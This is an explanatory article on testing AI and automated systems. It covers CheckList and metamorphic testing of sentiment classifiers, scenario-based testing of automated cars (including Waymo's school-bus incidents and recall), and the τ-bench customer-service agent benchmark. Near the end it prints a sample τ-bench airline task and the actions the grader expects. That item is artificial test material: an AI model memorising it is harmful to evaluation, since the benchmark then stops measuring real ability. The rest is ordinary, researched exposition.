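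Developers usually judge a classifier by its held-out accuracy. They train it on part of a labelled collection of texts, then measure the percentage of the remaining texts it labels correctly. But both parts come from the same collection and share its quirks. If few reviewers in the collection praise a film by calling it "not bad", a classifier can ignore the word "not" and still score well. Developers also can't tell from a single percentage what they need to fix.

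*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method called CheckList to fill this gap. It follows the practice of software engineers who test a program one function at a time, looking only at what goes in and what comes out. The paper won the best overall paper award at that year's Association for Computational Linguistics conference.

### Capabilities in rows, test types in columns

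A CheckList user fills in a matrix. The rows are capabilities that a classifier needs whatever its task. The paper suggests ten to start with, including vocabulary, negation, names, the order of events, robustness to typing errors, and fairness. The columns are three types of test, and a cell can hold several tests or none.

A minimum functionality test is a set of simple sentences with known answers, all aimed at one capability. To test negation, the user writes a template, "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}", and a list of words for each gap. With four negations ("didn't", "can't say I" and so on), five verbs ("love", "like") and ten things ("food", "flight", "service"), the template yields 4 × 5 × 10 = 200 sentences. All of them are negative, so the user supplies only one label. Google's sentiment service failed 76.4% of the sentences that Ribeiro and colleagues made from this template.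 Their software also uses a language model to suggest words for the lists. For "I really ___ the flight", it suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", which the user sorts into positive and negative.

An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the result. In one example, a customer tweets that she wants JetBlue to be the first airline to fly to Cuba, and the tester replaces "Cuba" with "Canada". The classifier fails if its label changes and its probability shifts by more than 0.1.

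In a directional expectation test, the result may change in only one direction. For example, the tester adds "You are lame." to a tweet complaining about an airline's service, which should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. The test allows the positive sentiment score to increase by up to 0.1, so the classifier would pass if the score rose from 0.20 to 0.25 but fail if it rose to 0.35.

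### Testing without knowing the right answer

The tweet about Canada should get the same label as the tweet about Cuba, whatever that label is, so a tester can run the comparison on thousands of unlabelled tweets.

The idea comes from ordinary software. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) deals with programs whose answers are hard to check. Suppose a program finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. Confirming that no shorter route exists may take as much work as finding the route. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. The tester swaps the start and the destination and runs the program again. If the two distances differ, at least one is wrong, although the tester may not know which. The tester can also pick a point along the route and check that the shortest distances from A to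 that point and from that point to B add up to the total. The paper gives an example program with a mistake in the line that updates its distances, and both checks reveal the mistake on the example network.

Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. For two inputs it has the form

$$R_{in}(x_1, x_2) \Rightarrow R_{out}(f(x_1), f(x_2))$$

where $f$ is the program. If the inputs stand in a certain relation (one is the other with start and destination swapped), the outputs must stand in a certain relation too (the distances are equal). Invariance and directional tests are metamorphic relations for text.

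A classifier that labelled every tweet positive would pass every invariance test, because its output would never change. Only tests with known answers, such as minimum functionality tests, would reveal the problem.

### Failures in services and models that scored well

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the paid sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019 and got similar results the following April. They also tested two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, which they had trained further on film reviews to held-out accuracies of 92.7% and 94.8%. The table shows some of the failure rates, in per cent.

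| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbouring letters swapped; label should stay | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Place name changed; label should stay | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Insult added; sentiment should not rise | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
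| "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "This aircraft is not private." (neutral) | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |

The paper prints mainly tests with high failure rates, so an average of the column would mean little. The research models' training data contained no neutral texts, which helps explain their results in the last row. These models did better than the commercial services on most other tests. This surprised the researchers, because the vendors advertised the services for social media and had years of customer complaints to learn from.

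In the fairness tests, the commercial services correctly labelled sentences such as "I am a black woman" neutral. BERT always gave a negative label when the adjective was "black", "gay", "lesbian" or "atheist", and a positive one when it was "Asian" or "straight". Ribeiro and colleagues add that passing tests this simple doesn't show that the commercial services are fair.

### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

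In another part of the study, BERT and RoBERTa had to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. BERT's accuracy on held-out data was 91.1% and RoBERTa's was 91.3%. But when one question asked about someone's life "before becoming an agent" and the other asked about it "after becoming an agent", BERT got every pair wrong and RoBERTa got every pair right.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) explains how this can happen. The equation $x + y = 10$ has many solutions and gives no reason to prefer one. Similarly, when a large model is trained, many settings of the weights fit the training data and held-out data equally well, and the procedure ends up with one of them for reasons as arbitrary as the random numbers it started from. If these solutions behave differently on unusual inputs, the developer can't tell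 from held-out accuracy which kind the procedure has produced. D'Amour and colleagues call such a procedure underspecified. They distinguish this from the more familiar case in which a bad habit improves the model's fit to the training data, because then two models trained the same way should show the same defect.

To test the explanation, they trained BERT five times from scratch with different random starting points, then trained each of the five further in 20 different random runs. The resulting 100 models had the same design and the same data, and all judged whether one sentence follows from another with an accuracy between 83.4% and 84.4%. The researchers then ran stress tests, including spelling errors, irrelevant negations, and pairs of sentences that share most of their words without one following from the other. On most of these tests, the models' scores differed by much more than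 one percentage point.

Ordinary accuracy was also a poor guide to which models would do well on the stress tests. The rank correlation between the two was 0.07 for the overlapping words, 0.17 or less for negation, and about 0.4 for spelling. These correlations are low partly because the models' accuracies were so close that their order was partly luck. But a developer choosing between such models would have to compare the same close accuracies.

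The models also differed in gender stereotyping. In a pronoun task, the 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate, but the correlation between a model's preference for "she" with a given job and the real share of women in that job ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result describes one trained model, not its design or training method. A team that retrains its classifier on the same data therefore has to run the whole suite again, even if the accuracy hasn't changed.

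### What the matrix adds for the people writing tests

A suite like this is useful only if testers can think of the right tests. Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment service, which already had its own benchmarks for negation and emojis. The team thought of roughly 30 tests, and the group had time to build about 20. These tests revealed many bugs the team hadn't known about. Some of the tests covered cases the researchers had missed, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou" and wishes like "I wish it was good".

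The researchers also ran a controlled comparison in which 18 people with experience in language processing had two hours to test BERT on the duplicate-question task. They worked in three equal groups. One group had no help, another had the list of capabilities, and the third had both the list and the template software. All three groups wrote only minimum functionality tests. Participants rated each failure from 1 to 5, and the bottom row of the table shows the number of tests that revealed a failure rated 3 or more.

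| Average per person | No help | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases in each test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Someone who had written none of the tests rated the bugs again and got nearly the same totals. Each group had only six people, so the figures are rough, but most of the gain seems to come from the list of capabilities. Templates multiplied the number of cases by 40 but raised the number of bugs found by less than one per person. As with the refund shop's variants, more sentences from one template add little information. At a correlation of 0.3, 198 of them provide about as much information as three unrelated sentences.

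### Objections to templates

Sentences made from templates are short and express a single idea, which real customers' sentences often don't. The wording of a template can also change a test's result. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) studied seven published templates for detecting whether a sentiment classifier scores sentences about men and women differently. They reworded the templates in 40 ways that kept the content, such as changing "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]" to "[person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation". The verdict changed in 13 of the 40 cases. A significant bias disappeared in nine, a new one appeared in three, and the bias switched from men to women in one.

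A model that fills in missing words was even more sensitive to wording. With the template "[person] is [trait]", it associated 22% of positive traits more strongly with men. Changing "is" to "was" raised the share to 67%, and changing it to "can be described as" lowered the share to 6%. If a developer had used only one of these templates, the result would have depended heavily on which one they chose.

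A suite is also limited by what its author thinks to test, because the matrix doesn't show which capabilities are missing from its rows. Measuring how much of the users' language a suite covers is a separate problem. *AutoTestForge* (2025) adds that CheckList has difficulty capturing how capabilities interact, as when a sentence contains both a negation and a change over time.

*SYNTHEVAL* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to find failures that people might not think of. For the sentiment task, the model wrote 100,000 sentences, and the researchers compared its labels with those of two ordinary classifiers. People then read the 10,000 sentences with the largest disagreements, looked for patterns, and turned 12 of them into templates. One of the classifiers, a large version of RoBERTa with 92.4% held-out accuracy, correctly labelled only 10% of sentences that followed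 the pattern "I thought this book was awful. I was wrong." Both classifiers failed every time on "a perfect little atrocity". The search can't find mistakes that the language model shares with the classifier, because they produce no disagreement.

A team that had tested RoBERTa only on "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", where its failure rate was 7.2%, would have had little reason to expect trouble with the sentence about the book. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Zhao and colleagues used a different version of the model and didn't accept "neutral" as an answer.

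As with the forbidden-refund batch, the failure rate on templates doesn't measure how often the model fails in use. BERT failed 85% of the sentences with a negation at the end, but it was right on 91.5% of the held-out film reviews that contained any kind of negation. Those made up 18% of the reviews, so mistakes on them lowered BERT's overall accuracy by only about 1.5 points, and a user with similar texts would rarely notice the weakness. Ribeiro and colleagues take this as a sign that the held-out figure is misleading.

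### Language models as test writers and as systems under test

Some researchers still produce variants with fixed rules. Karanam and Bhargav (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, changed about 200 sentences in four ways and ran them through a small sentiment classifier. Its labels stayed the same for 100% of sentences with a synonym swapped in, 98.5% with a typing error and 96.5% with a changed word order. Adding a negation should have reversed the label but did so in only 28.5% of cases. This figure measures the quality of the test sentences as well as that of the classifier, because the rules produced sentences such as "not the heavy-handed film is almost laughable as a consequence", for which no label is clearly right. The paper lists this sentence as a failure although the label did reverse.

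Language models write more grammatical variants. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 metamorphic relations from earlier papers and built software to run 36 of them. Simple code made the easy changes, such as typos, and the language model Hermes 2 made the harder ones, such as paraphrases. *LLMORPH* (2026) describes the software, which is open source so that others can add the remaining relations.

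Cho and colleagues tested three generative models, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, which were all old by 2026. The four tasks were sentiment, answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and identifying how two things in a text are related. The software flagged a broken relation in 18% of about 561,000 tests. GPT-4 had the lowest rate of the three models, at 14%. The rate for the sentiment task was 25%. In one case, GPT-4 judged correctly that a statement about a man performing didn't follow from the text, then reversed its judgement when the software paraphrased the input.

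The researchers checked 967 of the flags by hand and judged 62% to be genuine faults. Most false alarms came from the variants, such as a "misspelling" that turned "capital" into "apitpul", which few people would recognise. Others came from comparing free-text answers, because the software didn't always treat two ways of saying "unknown" as equivalent. The real failure rate may therefore be around 11% (62% of the 18%), but this estimate is rough because the hand-checked sample drew equally from every combination of model, task and relation.

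The researchers also had labelled answers for the original texts, so they could measure how often invariance testing missed errors. In about 27% of tests, the model's original answer was wrong but the relation still held, usually because the model repeated its mistake. In about 11%, the original answer was right and the software flagged a problem that the label alone would have missed. Metamorphic tests are therefore a poor replacement for labelled tests, but they take little effort to add.

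The flags also varied from run to run. When Cho and colleagues reran about 99,000 flagged tests until each had ten runs, only 28% failed every time, and 62% failed at least six times. They didn't rerun the tests that had passed, some of which would presumably have failed on another attempt.

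## Automated cars: tests built from traffic situations

The most direct test of an automated car is to let it drive on public roads and count the crashes. This takes a long time and may injure people, whereas a tester can run half a million sentences through a language model without a wrong label hurting anyone. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety.

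### Why driving alone can't prove a car safe

Crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Suppose an automated car has the same failure rate, $F$. Its chance of covering one mile without a death is $R = 1 - F$, and its chance of covering $n$ miles is $R^n$. As with the refund bot's clean batch, the question is how large $n$ must be for this chance to fall to 5%, or $1-C$ at a confidence level $C$ of 95%. Solving $R^n = 1-C$ for $n$ gives

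$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(R)} = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-0.0000000109)} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

The rule of three gives the same answer. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

The calculation also assumes that nobody dies during the test. A car as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of getting through 275 million miles without a death, and a car twice as safe would be involved in at least one death about three times in four. Testers who accept that some deaths will occur and want to estimate the rate need far more miles. The last row of the table applies Kalra and Paddock's formula to a car 20% safer than human drivers.

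| Aim, at 95% confidence | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Show a death rate no worse than human drivers', if no one dies | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Estimate the death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| Show that a car 20% safer really is safer | about 5 billion | about 230 years |

Injuries are easier to measure because human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough. In testimony on automated cars, RAND argued that a short driving test like the one for a human licence could demonstrate basic skills but not safety.

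Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has since driven distances that looked unrealistic in 2016. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), noted in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about 2 million a week. Human drivers would have caused about 77 reported injuries over 100 million miles, but only about one death. Waymo can therefore compare its injury rate with theirs, but has little basis yet for comparing deaths. The formula also assumes that the failure rate stays the same, but Waymo regularly changes its software, so miles driven with last year's version are weaker evidence about this year's.

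### From a sentence to a test case

Engineers therefore test the car in situations they choose, mostly in simulation. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018), Menzel and colleagues proposed describing these situations at three levels, and many later papers use the same levels.

A functional scenario describes a traffic situation in ordinary words. A cut-in might be described as "Our car is driving along a motorway, and a slower car from the next lane moves into the gap in front of it." People can discuss this description early in a project, but a simulator can't run it.

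A logical scenario turns the description into parameters and gives each a range. A concrete scenario picks one value from every range.

| Parameter | Range in the logical scenario | Value in one concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the tested car | 80–130 km/h | 108 km/h |
| Speed of the other car | 60–130 km/h | 72 km/h |
| Gap when the other car crosses the line | 5–60 m | 25 m |
| Duration of the lane change | 2–6 s | 3 s |
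| Hardest braking the road allows | 3–8 m/s² | 6 m/s² |

*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) defines a test case as a concrete scenario with a rule for passing and failing. Menzel and colleagues say that testers must also specify the test equipment.

Even when every value in a scenario is set, the vehicles' exact movements may not be. For example, another car can take three seconds to change lanes by drifting over steadily or by waiting and then swerving. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) therefore distinguishes scenarios that specify each vehicle's path from those that specify only attributes such as speed. Two teams that share only the attributes might run different tests without realizing it.

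*Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes the reverse process, in which engineers record a drive on a motorway, extract concrete scenarios from the recording and check which logical scenario each belongs to. If the recording contains a cut-in with a gap of 4 metres, the range in the table is too narrow. If a situation fits no logical scenario, the engineers have to add one.

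### Reducing the number of combinations

With ten values for each of the five parameters, the cut-in has 100,000 concrete scenarios. At 20 seconds each, one computer running in real time would need 23 days to simulate them all. Adding four kinds of weather, three light conditions and five types of vehicle would raise the number of scenarios for this one manoeuvre to 6 million.

Pairwise coverage reduces the number of tests by including every pair of values at least once, as in the refund shop's example. With ten values per parameter, this takes at least 100 tests, and software can find a set that isn't much larger. But a crash may require a short gap, a high closing speed and a slippery road all at once, and pairwise tests can miss that combination. Three parameters have 1,000 combinations, and 120 tests can include at most 120 of them.

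Pairwise tests also give no estimate of how often the car would crash in traffic, because rare and common situations count equally. Importance sampling can provide one. Testers deliberately run many dangerous cases, then reduce the weight of each to match how rarely it occurs. If $p(x)$ is the probability of situation $x$ in real traffic and $q(x)$ its probability in the test, the estimated crash rate from $N$ tests is

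$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if test $i$ ended in a crash and 0 if it didn't. Suppose one real cut-in in 1,000 is dangerous, and the car crashes in 5% of the dangerous ones and in none of the others. In 10,000 random cut-ins, testers would expect half a crash. If they make half of the 10,000 tests dangerous instead, they will see about 250 crashes. Each has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimate is one crash in 20,000 cut-ins, with a standard error of only about 6%.

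This precision depends on knowing how common dangerous cut-ins are. If the true figure is one in 500, the real crash rate is twice the estimate. A single crash among the supposedly harmless cases would matter even more, because it would have a weight of about 2, as much as 1,000 crashes in the dangerous group, and would raise the estimate to one in 4,000.

Engineers who want to find failures rather than estimate a failure rate can search for them. A program runs a few widely spaced cases, finds where the car came closest to a collision, and tries more cases nearby. If the car crashes with a gap of 10 metres and stops safely with one of 40, the program tries 25, then keeps halving the remaining interval. Eight simulations locate the boundary between crashing and stopping safely to within about 12 centimetres. The method assumes only one boundary. If the car misjudges gaps around 33 metres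 for some unrelated reason, halving may miss the problem. As with the refund shop's hardest cases, the share of crashes in a search doesn't measure how common crashes are on the road.

### When is a crash a failure?

No driver can avoid every collision. If a much slower car cuts in 3 metres ahead, even perfect brakes won't prevent a crash, so a rule that allowed no crashes would fail every system. Testers therefore compare the automated car with a reference driver, a simple mathematical model of a competent person in the same situation.

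Suppose the tested car is approaching the other car with closing speed $v$. The reference driver takes time $t$ to respond and then brakes at a constant rate $a$, while the other car keeps its speed. The gap shrinks by $vt$ before the braking starts and by $v^2/2a$ during it, so the driver avoids a collision if the gap is larger than

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

In the concrete scenario above, the closing speed is 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second. The table gives the smallest gap the reference driver can handle at that speed.

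| Response time | Dry road (6 m/s²) | Slippery road (3 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 13.3 m | 21.7 m |
| 1.0 s | 18.3 m | 26.7 m |
| 1.5 s | 23.3 m | 31.7 m |

With a response time of one second, the reference driver avoids a collision at the 25-metre gap on a dry road, so the automated car must avoid one too. On the slippery road, the reference driver would hit the other car at about 3 metres per second (11 km/h), so the automated car may also hit it, but at no more than that speed.

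The test is stricter when the reference driver is assumed to respond faster. An automated car that responds after 1.2 seconds needs 20.3 metres to stop on the dry road. It passes at every gap if the reference driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond, but fails at gaps between 18.3 and 20.3 metres if the reference driver takes one second. A result such as "safer than a human driver" is hard to interpret without knowing the response time assumed for the human.

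### Waymo's collision tests

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company tests its cars in urgent situations that other road users cause. Waymo compares the cars' performance with that of a simulated driver whose response time, steering and braking come from recordings of people in real traffic.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo collects scenarios from data on human driving, from its own test drives and from experts who know the system and the area where it will operate. The tests run in simulation, using sensor data that Waymo recorded on a test track or on the road, or generated by computer. The reference driver, called NIEON, is sober and always has their eyes on the danger, which makes the standard stricter than a comparison with average drivers, some of whom are drunk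 or looking at a phone. Waymo compares its system with NIEON on collisions and, separately, on collisions that would cause injury.

NIEON's response time isn't fixed. People respond quickly when a car suddenly swerves and more slowly when a danger develops gradually, so the model uses a straight line:

$$t = \alpha + \beta u$$

Here $u$ is the time the situation takes to become clearly dangerous. Lowering the intercept $\alpha$ makes the driver react faster in every situation, much like choosing a person with quicker reactions from the population. In the cut-in example, lowering it by 0.2 seconds would shorten the smallest manageable gap by 2 metres. The method is open to inspection, but Waymo sets the intercept, and therefore the difficulty of its own test, according to the lowest level of safety it considers acceptable.

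In January 2026, a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near her school in Santa Monica, California, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo as saying that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it hit her, and that, according to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. If these figures are right, the human driver's car would have had more than five times as much energy on impact.

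But the model starts from the moment the child appeared and uses the speed the car was already going. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby, and a careful driver might already have slowed to 10 miles per hour. A test that measures only responses leaves out that earlier slowing. NHTSA opened an investigation that includes how the car is meant to behave around schools at drop-off time, which is more relevant to this problem.

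### Crash rates on public roads

Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, listed every collision and minor contact in Waymo's early operations on public roads. Whenever a safety driver had taken control, they simulated what the car would have done otherwise and also counted any contact the simulation predicted. The cars never ran off the road or hit a fixed object, which human drivers often do. Some of the collisions arose from difficult situations other drivers had created.

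More recently, Waymo has claimed 12 times fewer crashes with injuries to pedestrians than human benchmarks. Koopman quotes this claim critically in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. The ratio depends partly on the benchmark. Many human crashes are never reported to the police, and Kalra and Paddock show that correcting for this raises the human injury rate from 77 to 103 per 100 million miles and doubles the crash rate. A company that reports every minor contact should compare itself with the corrected figures, although these are estimates.

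A twelvefold difference is too large for such a correction to explain. But crash rates leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash, such as driving past stopped school buses, which Waymo's cars were doing in autumn 2025.

### The school buses

American school buses stop in the road to let children on and off. They flash red lights and swing out a stop sign on an arm, and drivers must wait until the arm goes back in. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus, then drove around its front and down its other side while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, noting that other incidents were likely given how much the cars were driving. Waymo first said, according to Insurance Journal (2025), that the car had approached from an angle where the lights and the sign weren't visible.

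Waymo's engineers found a different problem that month, which the company explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. The feature had caused no such trouble until a software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. Most cars received the release in mid-September. With the new software, the system sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the road.

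The release had evidently passed whatever tests Waymo ran on it. The report doesn't describe them, but the failure suggests which tests would have missed it. The car slowed or stopped correctly but set off again too soon, so a test that ended once the car had stopped would have recorded a pass. The feature and the new prediction method might each have worked in separate tests, because the mistake arose only when they were used together. A collision-avoidance test would have recorded no collisions, since no car hit anyone.

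A better logical scenario would include how long the bus stands still (say, 10 seconds to three minutes), the car's direction of approach, the number of lanes, the pattern of the lights, and whether other drivers are ignoring the sign. The car would pass only if it stayed still until the arm had gone back in. Such a scenario is easy to write after the event, but writing it beforehand would have required someone to realise that a change in how the car predicts traffic could affect how it waits.

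Waymo decided on 30 October to release a correction outside its normal schedule. It updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, after what it called "successful validation", and filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles in December. It told NHTSA of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the cars were now better than human drivers in these situations and refused to suspend service in school districts.

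Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year when it wrote to Waymo on 20 November. Five had occurred that month, after Waymo told the district that it had updated the software, according to KSL's *Probe reports Waymo self-driving cars illegally passed school buses 19 times*. Some cars didn't receive the update until the 17th, so those five don't show that it failed. By mid-January the total was 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The five additional violations show that the problem wasn't solved, but they are too few, over eight weeks that included the holidays, to show whether the rate had fallen.

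The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't impose rules, published preliminary findings on one of these cases in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). According to these findings, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on the morning of 12 January. The car then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered "No", although the lights were flashing and the arms were out, and the car drove past.

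This failure was different from the one in the recall. The software had stopped the car and asked for help, but the person who was supposed to prevent mistakes gave a wrong answer. A simulation of the driving software alone would not include that person. To test the whole system, Waymo would have to show its remote staff video of buses, under normal time pressure, and count the wrong answers. British police rely on a similar human check after a face match, which NPL's tests of the algorithm didn't cover.

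Waymo claimed that its cars were still better than human drivers. On 12 January, five human drivers passed the same bus. In a statement to CBS News for *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, cited more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin and thousands of school bus encounters a week by Waymo's cars nationwide. But Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so the comparison requires the number of times each group met a stopped bus there. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for this number for every car. It also asked for all of Waymo's tests and simulations of the behaviour and the criteria used in them. Koopman objects to the comparison itself, because Waymo knew of the danger and chose to keep driving near the buses.

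Waymo also said it met with the Austin school district in December to review data collection on different light patterns and conditions (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). The 12 January violation came after that meeting.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents occurred after the correction. The correction may still have had some effect, since the faulty release was widely used for only about two months and the later period lasted almost a year. Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, but part of that time was the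 summer holiday, when few school buses run. NHTSA has not yet established what caused the later incidents.

### What simulations and catalogues leave out

A simulation can model the car, its sensors or other people inaccurately. Suppose a simulator uses a braking deceleration of 7 m/s² for a road where the car can only reach 6 m/s². In the cut-in example, the smallest safe gap would be 17.1 metres in the simulation but 18.3 metres on the road, so a car that passed the test at 18 metres would crash in reality. At twice the closing speed, the error grows to almost 5 metres.

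A simulated braking test needs an accurate tyre model but can use crude images, whereas a test of whether the car recognises flashing lights needs realistic images and hardly depends on the tyres. *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024) therefore aims for simulations that are valid enough for the test at hand. *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (2021) proposes a method for assigning each test case to suitable equipment. Testers can then run most cut-ins in simulation and repeat some of those near the boundary between crash and no crash on a track, to check that the boundary is in the same place.

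Other road users are harder to model. If the tested car brakes earlier than the car in a recording did, the driver behind should react, but a recorded driver repeats the original path. Schwall and colleagues' predictions of collisions have the same weakness, because nobody knows what the other drivers would have done.

A catalogue of scenarios can also omit whole situations. Lung and Carlson report that during a large power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped and blocked traffic because the traffic lights were out. A single car could pass a test at a junction with no working lights even if it waited a minute for help, but that test wouldn't show what happens when hundreds of cars wait at once.

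### International rules

UN Regulation 157 applies to automated lane keeping, in which a car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself within its lane on a motorway. Its basic requirement is that the system avoid collisions that a competent and careful human driver could avoid, and cut-ins are among its main test situations. According to *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*, one manufacturer has derived logical scenarios for its own system from the regulation. ISO 34502, a voluntary international standard, sets out a process for scenario-based safety testing. It groups dangerous situations by whether the difficulty comes from what the car perceives, what other traffic does, or how the vehicle handles. The standard expects the car to avoid only collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, so under both documents someone has to decide what a good driver could have prevented.

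Robotaxis need broader rules, because city streets have school buses, cyclists and children. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules consist of a UN Regulation for approving vehicles, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as number 185, and a parallel Global Technical Regulation.

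The Global Technical Regulation requires manufacturers to combine simulation, track tests and tests on real roads, according to the summary of the proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). They must also present a safety case, which is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that the system can do all of the driving safely. A long list of passed scenarios is only part of that argument, since manufacturers must also explain why those scenarios are enough.

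Manufacturers must also run a safety management system and keep monitoring and reporting after release. Waymo noticed its first school bus incident through its own monitoring, and cameras on Austin's buses recorded many of the others. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the new rules but called them a beginning "rather than the definitive validation" of the technology.

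## Customer-service agents: simulated customers and database checks

Testers of customer-service agents use a language model to play the customer, who has to answer whatever the agent writes. In a driving simulation, by contrast, a few equations can control another car cutting in. After the conversation, a program checks whether the agent left the company's records as it should have.

The best-known test of this kind is τ-bench (tau stands for "tool-agent-user"). Shunyu Yao and colleagues at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released it in June 2024. It has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline.

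### One airline task from start to finish

The agent gets a written policy and a set of tools, which are small programs that read or change a database of customers and bookings. The simulated customer gets an instruction that the agent can't see. The grader, an ordinary program, has a record of what the database should look like at the end.

In a sample task, the simulated customer has instructions to be concise and to ask the agent to change her latest booking so that she flies to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. If the agent can't change it, she wants the agent to cancel it and book a new flight. The agent's policy gives the current time as 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024. It forbids changes to basic economy tickets and forbids cancelling them more than 24 hours after booking.

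The customer asks for the change. The agent looks up the booking with a tool and finds a basic economy ticket, bought at 6 p.m. on 14 May, so it must refuse the change. But only 21 hours have passed since the booking, so the agent may cancel and rebook when the customer asks. It calls one tool to cancel the old ticket and another to book the flight to San Francisco.

The grader then compares the database with the one that the required actions would have produced. The agent fails if it changed the ticket directly, if it overlooked the 24-hour rule and refused to cancel, or if it booked the wrong day. If the customer also needs information, such as the size of a refund, the grader searches the agent's messages for the right figure. The order of the conversation and the agent's wording don't affect the grade, so the grader can check thousands of conversations without anyone reading them.

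### Succeeding every time

A company cares whether its agent handles the same request correctly every time. τ-bench therefore introduced the measure pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all $k$ attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks.

To estimate it, testers run each of the $T$ tasks $n$ times and count the successes, $c_i$ for task $i$. They then ask what share of all possible groups of $k$ runs contains only successes:

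$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Suppose an agent solves a task in eight of ten runs. Of the 210 ways to pick four of those runs, 70 include only successes, so the estimated chance that four attempts all succeed is one in three. Raising 80% to the fourth power would give 41%, but this method overestimates the chance on average because the 80% is itself a noisy estimate.

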